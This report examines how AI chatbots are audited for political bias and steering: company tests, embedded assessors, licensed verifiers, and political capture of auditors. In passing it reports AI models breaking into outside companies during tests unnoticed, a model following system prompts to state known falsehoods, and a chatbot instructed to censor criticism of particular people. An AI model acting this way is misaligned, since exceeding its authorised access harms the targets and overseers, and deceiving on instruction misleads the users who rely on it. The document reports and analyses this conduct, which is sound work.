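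In the same small test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of a request for an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10, a difference that an average would hide. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. This is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment on one request, but it shows little about the model's overall lean.

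Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test because the company released the prompts and the grader's instructions under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Critics who distrust the topics or Claude's grading can substitute other topics or another grader.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) appeared five weeks before Anthropic's test. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military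 isn't defending the border.

GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- *User invalidation* means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation* means repeating the user's political stance in stronger terms.
- *Personal political expression* means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage* means stressing one legitimate view and omitting others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
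- *Political refusal* means declining a political question without a good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity the most.

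These results reflect how ChatGPT handles partisan users as much as its own default position. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the paper's contents don't match its language of objectivity. On this test, a chatbot that echoed every user's politics would score badly even if its owner had no political aim, while one that calmly gave everyone the same slightly slanted summary would score fairly well.

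OpenAI published examples of its prompts and a shortened version of the grader's instructions. Outsiders can use these to build a similar test, but they can't rerun the original. OpenAI also tested only its own models, so readers can't tell whether 0.1 is good by industry standards. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterms, called the company a leader in such evaluations but gave no new scores.

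The test leaves out answers that use web search, on the grounds that separate systems find and select the sources. This is a large omission, because steering can also enter through the choice of sources.

### Measuring real conversations

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. No academic could make that measurement, because only OpenAI can sample what all its users ask. Outsiders can invent realistic questions or recruit volunteers.

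OpenAI's ceiling of 0.01% applies to all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate of bias among political responses could be much higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share on ChatGPT were similar, OpenAI's ceiling would allow for bias in about one political response in 575. It would also allow for 900,000 biased answers a week if ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each received ten answers in that time.

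OpenAI did not say how many responses it sampled or what score counted as a sign of bias. It must have used a cut-off above zero, since even its own reference answers didn't score zero. A small tilt in every answer about taxes could stay below the cut-off and go uncounted. To find that kind of tilt, OpenAI would have to average the direction of thousands of answers, as outside auditors do.

Anthropic's traffic study measured what people ask, not whether Claude's answers lean, but an outside auditor could use it to decide what to test. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations, or around 25 in a sample of that size. By Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures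 than on prominent contests. Voters know least about such races, so a slanted answer could matter more there, but neither company's test concentrates on them.

### What the other companies publish

Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025 with *The Llama 4 herd*, which reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics. In Anthropic's test seven months later, a Llama 4 model refused 9%. The prompts were different, so both figures may be right, but the gap shows how much a company can improve its result by choosing its own prompts.

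xAI has disclosed little about political bias in its model cards, but it does publish Grok's system prompts. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro drew a complaint from the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, that it mentioned tests without giving their results. The complaint was about safety testing in general. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor xAI was known to have published a political test as detailed as Anthropic's.

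### Prompts and specifications as promises

A published instruction gives auditors something more definite to test than a score. Anthropic publishes the full system prompt for Claude.ai, and its 2025 post lists examples of the traits it trains into Claude. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits ChatGPT to being objective by default. OpenAI also says the model should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction.

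Some of these promises are easy to check. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and an auditor with API access can count how often it does so. But OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" is too vague to test until someone defines bias, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is no agreed definition.

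The promises also don't apply everywhere. Businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic encourages but doesn't require them to copy its even-handedness wording. If a news app built on Claude leans to one side, the auditor first has to find out whose prompt is responsible.

A broken promise shows that the model did not behave as the company said it intended, which could be due to bad training or hidden instructions. This evidence is most useful when a regulator such as the FTC already has the company's internal records and can compare them with the promise.

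### Whether a company would report its own steering

Companies report the political choices they are proud of. The traits Anthropic has published for Claude include respecting "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which is a deliberate decision about how Claude should discuss politics. Fisher and colleagues, who argue that moderation is itself a political position, might call this steering. Users who dislike the choice can at least read about it and use another model.

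A company may also disclose weaknesses that make steering easier. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts telling it to assert something it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. Whoever writes the system prompt could exploit this. The even-handedness score does not reflect this weakness, so a reader who looked only at that score would see steady improvement.

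Steering by a rogue employee is harder to catch. Companies run most of these tests before release, on a version of the model they have selected, so a test would not have caught an edit like the one to Grok's live prompt in May 2025. Companies could catch such edits by asking the live chatbot a fixed set of political questions every day. They can also miss serious problems for months. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, after a security incident at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies during tests without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time.

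A company that secretly steers its model on its leaders' orders has little reason to report it. It could leave the affected subject out of the topics it tests, or publish an average that hides the steering. Lying is riskier, because employees can leak the real results, and a published score that contradicts internal tests would be good evidence in a deception case. The practical danger is therefore an accurate report that doesn't reveal the steering. A company's self-test is good evidence about the questions it includes, but it provides almost no evidence about any the company chose to leave out.

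### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors could ask some of those other questions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

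In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding how models work. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

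Neither company was known to have put political steering in scope by early December 2026. The assessors' previous work has also focused on other subjects. For the September system card, METR tested how far Claude could automate AI research. Anthropic says there that it ran most evaluations itself and used outside testers to inform its judgments about systemic risks. A Claude model graded the political test.

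METR's staff at Anthropic might still come across steering, since an employee's access could include the system prompt's history or messages about it. Anthropic has no veto, which suggests that they could report what they found. At OpenAI, an assessor who found a partisan instruction while studying something else would have to check whether the agreed scope allowed them to report it. The access may also be the wrong kind, since Goodfire specialises in reading a model's internal activity, which reveals little about steering.

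Redaction and delay would do more damage in a political audit than in most others. After redaction, readers might learn that a hidden instruction existed but not its wording, as with vetted researchers under the DSA. If an assessor had discovered such an instruction on 1 October 2026 and agreed to a five-week delay, the public would have read about it after the midterms.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't remove them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, much as Meta's academic partners had "independence by permission" in 2020. An assessor who wants the arrangement to continue has a reason to avoid a dispute over a subject outside its main mission.

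Even so, resident assessors have an advantage over visitors, who get little time to test each model. Anthropic released new top models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier release, thezvi complained that outside testers had only days and that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision. Assessors who stay between releases can learn where the records are and notice when a test disappears. For the arrangement to be useful against steering, the companies would need to add steering to its scope, include prompt and training logs, and let assessors publish the text of any political instruction they found.

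### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House has asked companies to hire auditors as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

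Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards are set, and it can write the first contract around the controls it already has. The commitments are also voluntary, so an auditor who met resistance would have no right of access to premises and data like the one in the DSA.

As of early December, there was no public sign that these audits would cover political steering. They could cover it indirectly, because rules about who may edit a system prompt are an internal control. An auditor could check that a second person approves every edit and that the log can't be altered. This check would have been relevant to both unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025, but it would not detect an instruction that executives had properly approved.

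### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals would give private auditors a formal legal role. In the version associated with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers against those outcomes. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules go out of date, while private specialists can update their methods.

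AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes federal and state action on IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered stronger legal protection failed, and Virginia has ordered a study.

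The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. An IVO that refused to certify clients could lose them to a more lenient one, so competition might lower standards. X changed its DSA auditor after receiving negative opinions, which gives this objection some support, although nobody has shown that the opinions were the reason.

Freedman and Hadfield argue for the FRONTIER Act but don't address who pays. Freedman leads Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the model legislation, so neither is a neutral observer. They argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that aviation, medicine and finance all rely on outside checks. The comparison with finance both supports and weakens their argument, because public companies also pay their auditors, and that arrangement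 has produced mostly reliable audits and some famous failures.

The better reply is that a government can revoke an IVO's licence, which gives the IVO a reason not to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would also have IVOs report to federal overseers as well as to their clients. These measures help only if the overseer checks a sample of the IVO's work, because otherwise it can't tell a lenient IVO from one whose clients are all well run.

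AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk of accidents, so it has a reason to inspect its customers carefully. This works well for a model that helps someone damage a power grid, because the victims can sue for a measurable loss. It works poorly for political steering, because a voter who read a slanted summary of a carbon tax has no obvious claim for damages, which leaves the insurer little reason to look for the slant.

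The FRONTIER Act covers catastrophic risk, so an IVO licensed under it would have no duty to examine a chatbot's politics. Lawmakers could add that duty, but they would first have to define the outcome they wanted. An official can set a threshold for a dangerous capability and leave the method to the verifier. But a threshold for political answers depends on the baseline, so whoever wrote the standard would be deciding what counts as neutral for every licensed verifier.

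## How political interests can capture an audit

Companies can influence an audit by choosing and paying the auditor, and politicians and campaign groups can influence one too. *Political capture* is control of an auditor's questions, standards or findings by a party with a political stake in the result. Such a party may decide who does the auditing, what counts as neutral or which models to test. It may also have the power to punish a company for its chatbot's answers, or an auditor for its findings. Political capture often leaves the data unaltered, so every number in a captured audit can be accurate.

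### Who appoints the auditor

Congress limited each party to three of the five seats on the FTC, which now wants to act against hidden ideological aims in chatbots. In March 2025 President Trump removed both Democratic commissioners, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Supporters of the removals say that officials who enforce the law should answer to an elected president. Critics say that Congress wanted consumer protection to survive a change of government. As a result of the removals, no Democrat was on the commission in July 2026 to vote on the chatbot proposal or publish a dissent.

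The European Commission is also a political body. National governments nominate its members and the European Parliament approves them. Besides enforcing the DSA, the Commission proposes laws and negotiates trade deals. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter reminding Elon Musk of X's duties under it, hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton reasoned that the broadcast would also reach people in the EU, where X had to limit the spread of harmful content. Trump's supporters saw the letter as a regulator threatening a candidate's interview. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners.

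A finding that ChatGPT was slanted would have to pass more checks than Breton's letter did. The European commissioners come from 27 countries and several political families, they must give reasons for a decision, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. But the Commission itself opens the case, decides it and sets the fine. It also has to consider how the US government will react in trade talks, which could as easily make it too lenient with an American company as too harsh.

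### Missouri's question about presidents

On 23 June 2025 the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025), the branch that ran the test, reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

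Sixteen days later Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked for all documents on the training data, weighting and design that had led Copilot to rank Trump unfavourably. The letter says that Copilot put Trump last, but the state's own evidence contradicts this. The MRC article cited in the letter says that Copilot refused to give a ranking, and a press release from Bailey's office names only the other three chatbots as having ranked Trump last.

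Bailey said he was protecting consumers. He argued that companies present their chatbots as neutral finders of facts, so a distorted answer might break Missouri's law against deceptive trade practices. He said the chatbots had disregarded Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. In the letter, he also recalled Missouri's lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies and treated biased chatbots as a new form of the same censorship.

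Nobody disputes that the embassy moved, but a ranking also requires deciding how much weight to give that move relative to, say, a president's remarks about a far-right march. People who know the same history will disagree about this. By treating a low ranking as a factual error, Attorney General Bailey made his own judgement the baseline.

The letters asked for voluntary answers but cited the state's enforcement powers and suggested that a company might lose a federal legal immunity. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports the views of two First Amendment scholars. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an official may not threaten a consumer protection case to change how companies' products describe the president. The relevant precedent is *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision against a New York regulator who had pressed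 insurers to drop a gun-rights group. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought the claim ridiculous but warned that companies might give in anyway because they have political reasons to appease officials.

Platformer, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, also noted that Bailey sent no letter to xAI, although Grok had just produced its "MechaHitler" posts. Grok had put Trump first, so the MRC's question gave Bailey no reason to write to xAI. The choice of question in effect determined which companies had to answer to him.

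In Bailey's defence, someone has to ask for the internal records that could show what caused a lean. Two of the letter's questions would belong in any audit of steering: whether Microsoft had a policy of treating people differently because of their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that its algorithms did so in practice. Bailey would have had a much stronger case if he had put those two questions to every large chatbot company, rather than to four companies because of where a president came in a list.

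### Which models the government tests

The federal government has tested Chinese models for political content more carefully. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This part of the evaluation used 190 open questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

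TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, which is less dramatic than the ratio sounds.

Politics shaped this audit's choice of models and narratives. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI put the same questions to the American models, which is a fair control, but it looked only for the Chinese government's narratives. A model that repeated the US government's position on a trade dispute would therefore have passed.

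The officials have a good reason to test Chinese models, because Chinese law makes political demands on them. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that DeepSeek covertly aligns its answers with party propaganda "as required by Chinese law". Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence and has less at stake in American industrial policy, reached a similar conclusion in *Guided Intelligence*. It tested products built on Chinese models and found that developers struggled to remove the party's guidance from them. CAISI was under political direction and had a commercial rival to criticise, but its main finding still appears to be right.

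*Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a similar difference in a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluation's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so an auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect.

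Readers can't follow these scores over time. NIST warns that results from the two evaluations aren't comparable because CAISI enlarged its set of questions between them. NIST's May 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capabilities and cost but gives no political score.

### China's tests before release

The Chinese government requires tests of political content before the public can use a chatbot. The Washington Times (2025) describes a 2023 directive requiring companies to teach their models to follow "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. In February 2024, a Chinese committee issued TC260-003, a technical standard for carrying out these assessments.

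The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns threats to state power, the socialist system and national unity. Assessors test the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions the company has marked as off limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of another sample, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

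The government says its rules protect national security and the public interest while helping the industry develop. European regulators would recognize some of the 31 risks, such as ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The procedure is also clearer than anything in Missouri's letters, because companies know the pass marks in advance.

But the audit is itself a form of steering. A company can't release its chatbot until the answers are acceptable, so it trains the model to give acceptable answers. The slant that CAISI later measured in Chinese is roughly what the test rewards. The state sets the standard, oversees the assessment and can keep a product off the market, powers that Missouri and CAISI hold only in part. An American or European law that made a political score a condition of release would work the same way, whatever values it named.

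### The FTC's demands to Media Matters and NewsGuard

Officials can also target the auditor. Media Matters for America, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued, alleging that the group had used unusual accounts and refreshed their feeds until such pairings appeared. The allegation raises a reasonable question about method, which an auditor can settle by publishing its data.

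In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand. According to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the agency wanted the group's analyses of advertising on social media, the data and code needed to replicate them, its budgets, and all its communications with a list of other organisations. Many auditors publish data and code by choice, but having to hand over private correspondence could do more harm, because sources and partners may stop talking to an auditor whose messages could end up with the government.

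The FTC said it was looking for possible collusion in the advertising industry, not retaliating, according to Law360's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. Competing advertisers who agree to boycott an outlet may break antitrust law, and a group that supplied the list of outlets could have relevant evidence. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. In October, the appeals court voted two to one to leave the order in place, MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports. President Obama appointed both judges in the majority, and President Trump appointed the dissenter.

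Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement in May, in which the FTC withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one to the group. The appeals court therefore never gave a final ruling. Federal courts had earlier blocked investigations of the group by the attorney general of Texas and by Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

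Other auditors may not get the same protection. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to stop an agency's demand before the agency has tried to enforce it.

In May 2025 the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news outlets' reliability to advertisers and others. The demand covered NewsGuard's methods and communications, along with the identities of its staff and the outlets it had rated since 2018, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Six months earlier, Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard says that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets on both left and right have complained about low ratings. It handed over more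 than 41,000 pages before suing in February 2026, and did not get an injunction. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC said the company could not show retaliation and had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand, saying that a settlement with three large advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had agreed not to direct clients' money according to views on the accuracy of news or on journalistic standards unless a client explicitly asked. Omnicom had already accepted similar terms in return for approval of a merger. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made things worse because the government was now keeping customers away from the company.

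Judge Dabney Friedrich denied a preliminary injunction, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court heard NewsGuard's case that autumn, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, and there was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

The FTC's conduct here has also drawn criticism from outside the left. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that it clearly fails the test in *Vullo*. The two cases also show that winning a dispute over documents may not protect an auditor, since a regulator can still cut the auditor's income through its customers.

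### Visa bans and congressional pressure

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Breton, who had left the Commission the year before. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had unsuccessfully sued; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

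Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had led organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. The European Commission condemned the bans. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

Governments have wide freedom to decide which foreigners to admit, and Breton had at least held the kind of public power that the officials complained about. The other four ran private organisations that can publish and persuade but can't fine anyone. A European who audits American chatbots may now wonder whether they will lose or be refused a visa because of an unwelcome finding, and they would need one to work as an embedded assessor in San Francisco.

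The House Judiciary Committee, under Republican chairman Jim Jordan, has argued in reports that the EU's Digital Services Act leads to the removal of lawful American speech, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, and that some researchers have helped governments censor. It has also issued subpoenas, including one in 2023 to Stanford University over the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied false claims about elections. Stanford cut the Observatory back in 2024. It denied that outside pressure was the reason and pointed to expiring grants, but it had also spent heavily on lawyers.

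In March 2025, Jordan demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out, according to Platformer, whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. This is a proper subject for Congress, since a government that secretly pressed a company to slant its model would be responsible for the steering. The committee has also published documents useful to auditors, including the Commission's full reasoning for its fine on X. The risk is that the committee investigates pressure from only one administration, while a state attorney general from Jordan's party is writing to the same companies about their answers on Trump.

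### Auditors with a cause or a product

An auditor with a political or commercial interest can still produce sound evidence if others can rerun the test. The MRC published much of what others would need to do that: the exact wording of its question about antisemitism, the date, the names of the chatbots and which of them could search the web. But its account mentions no repeated attempts and quotes the answers selectively. It also includes no comparison question on which a Democrat might be expected to come last, so readers can't tell a slant against Trump from the effect of a question that forces the model to rank somebody last.

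The group designed a better comparison in July 2025. According to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, it asked seven chatbots whether each leader on a list, including presidents of both parties from Lincoln onwards, was good at the job. But it demanded one-word answers, which ruled out the balanced replies that Stray and colleagues found both sides tend to approve of.

A Fox News article built around the MRC's claims described how three chatbots answered a question about recent developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate. They said little or nothing about offensive posts that Fox had just reported, and Fox used that scoop as the baseline for judging their answers. Google replied that Gemini is designed to give neutral answers that favour no ideology or candidate. The omission might reflect a slant, or the story, only days old, might not have reached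 the chatbots' usual sources.

The America First Policy Institute, which former officials of Trump's first administration founded, based its brief on AI transparency on published studies, which readers can look up, and ran no tests of its own. In one study, 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 political questionnaires, and the exception was a model deliberately trained to lean right. In another, right-leaning outlets made up less than 1% of the news citations in AI answers. The institute does not give those outlets' share of the relevant reporting, so readers cannot tell whether 1% is too low. All its examples of bias are in one direction, and it omits the two unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt in 2025.

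NewsGuard is in a dispute with the government and sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. In September 2026, its analysts published an audit in *Politico* of 168 chatbot answers to election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of 12 sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

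Each of the seven chatbots gave 24 of the 168 answers. ChatGPT's rate of 70.8% is 17 out of 24, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Grok had the lowest rate, at 7 out of 24. The gap between those two is probably real, but 24 answers each are too few to rank the other five reliably. NewsGuard also built its prompts around the 12 sites, so the overall figure doesn't show how often an ordinary question about an election would lead to one of them.

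Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. Someone could present this as evidence that chatbots favour the left, but NewsGuard itself offered the innocent explanation that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. That counts in NewsGuard's favour, as does its joint test with a news organisation, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The test found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims spread by foreign states, and a company that sells protection from bad sources had little commercial reason to publish such a reassuring result.

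Another private audit shows why the scoring rules need to be public too. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So at least 54% must have failed only on a judgement about bias or sources. Outsiders can check the factual errors against the record, but they would need Forum AI's definition of bias to check the rest.

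### Safeguards against capture

An auditor can guard against selective reporting by preregistering a test, which means fixing the prompts, models and scoring rules before seeing any answers. If a campaign group tested a model with no lean on 20 questions, each at the 5% significance level, it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, and it could publish that result and omit the others. CAISI took a similar precaution in its capability tests of DeepSeek V4 by committing to its benchmarks in advance.

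Publishing political prompts early would let companies train their models on them. An auditor can avoid this by first publishing only a hash of the prompt file, then releasing the prompts with the results. However, preregistration does not correct a biased standard. China's tests, for example, set their pass marks in advance but are still biased.

An auditor can let a panel drawn from opposing political camps decide which answers are slanted. Each camp would choose its own members, and the panel would call an answer slanted only if a majority of each camp agreed. Such a panel would probably have rejected Missouri's complaint, but it might have found slant in an instruction like the one that told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. One camp can protect a slant it likes by refusing to agree, so the panel should also publish its split votes. The rule suits a country with two main parties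 better than one like Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament, and it leaves out people who belong to neither camp.

Having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to end an audit or soften a finding. It helps less when they share the same politics or when one regulator has power over all of them. For example, NewsGuard's potential customers included several of the world's largest advertising groups, and the FTC reached similar terms with four of them. An auditor would be safer with different kinds of funders in different countries, such as a university, a foundation and a public research programme abroad.

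Rival auditors can correct one another if they run the same test. The Swedish agency's work makes CAISI's findings on Chinese models more believable because the two governments have different interests. If the MRC and Media Matters each audited chatbots with their own questions, readers would probably believe whichever group they already trusted. A joint audit would be more useful if each group wrote half the prompts and both scored all the answers. Sceptics would have little reason to dispute the scores both groups agreed on, and readers could trace any disagreements to specific prompts and judgements.

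Lawmakers can also require disclosure without defining a neutral answer. The America First Policy Institute's proposal would require the largest developers to disclose their training objectives, content policies and neutrality tests, and would protect employees who report violations. Such a rule gives officials less power over answers than Missouri claimed, but a partisan enforcer could still accuse only unfriendly companies of disclosing too little. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the same disclosure form and deadline for every company above a certain size, and by requiring the enforcer to publish its reasons whenever it opens or drops a case.
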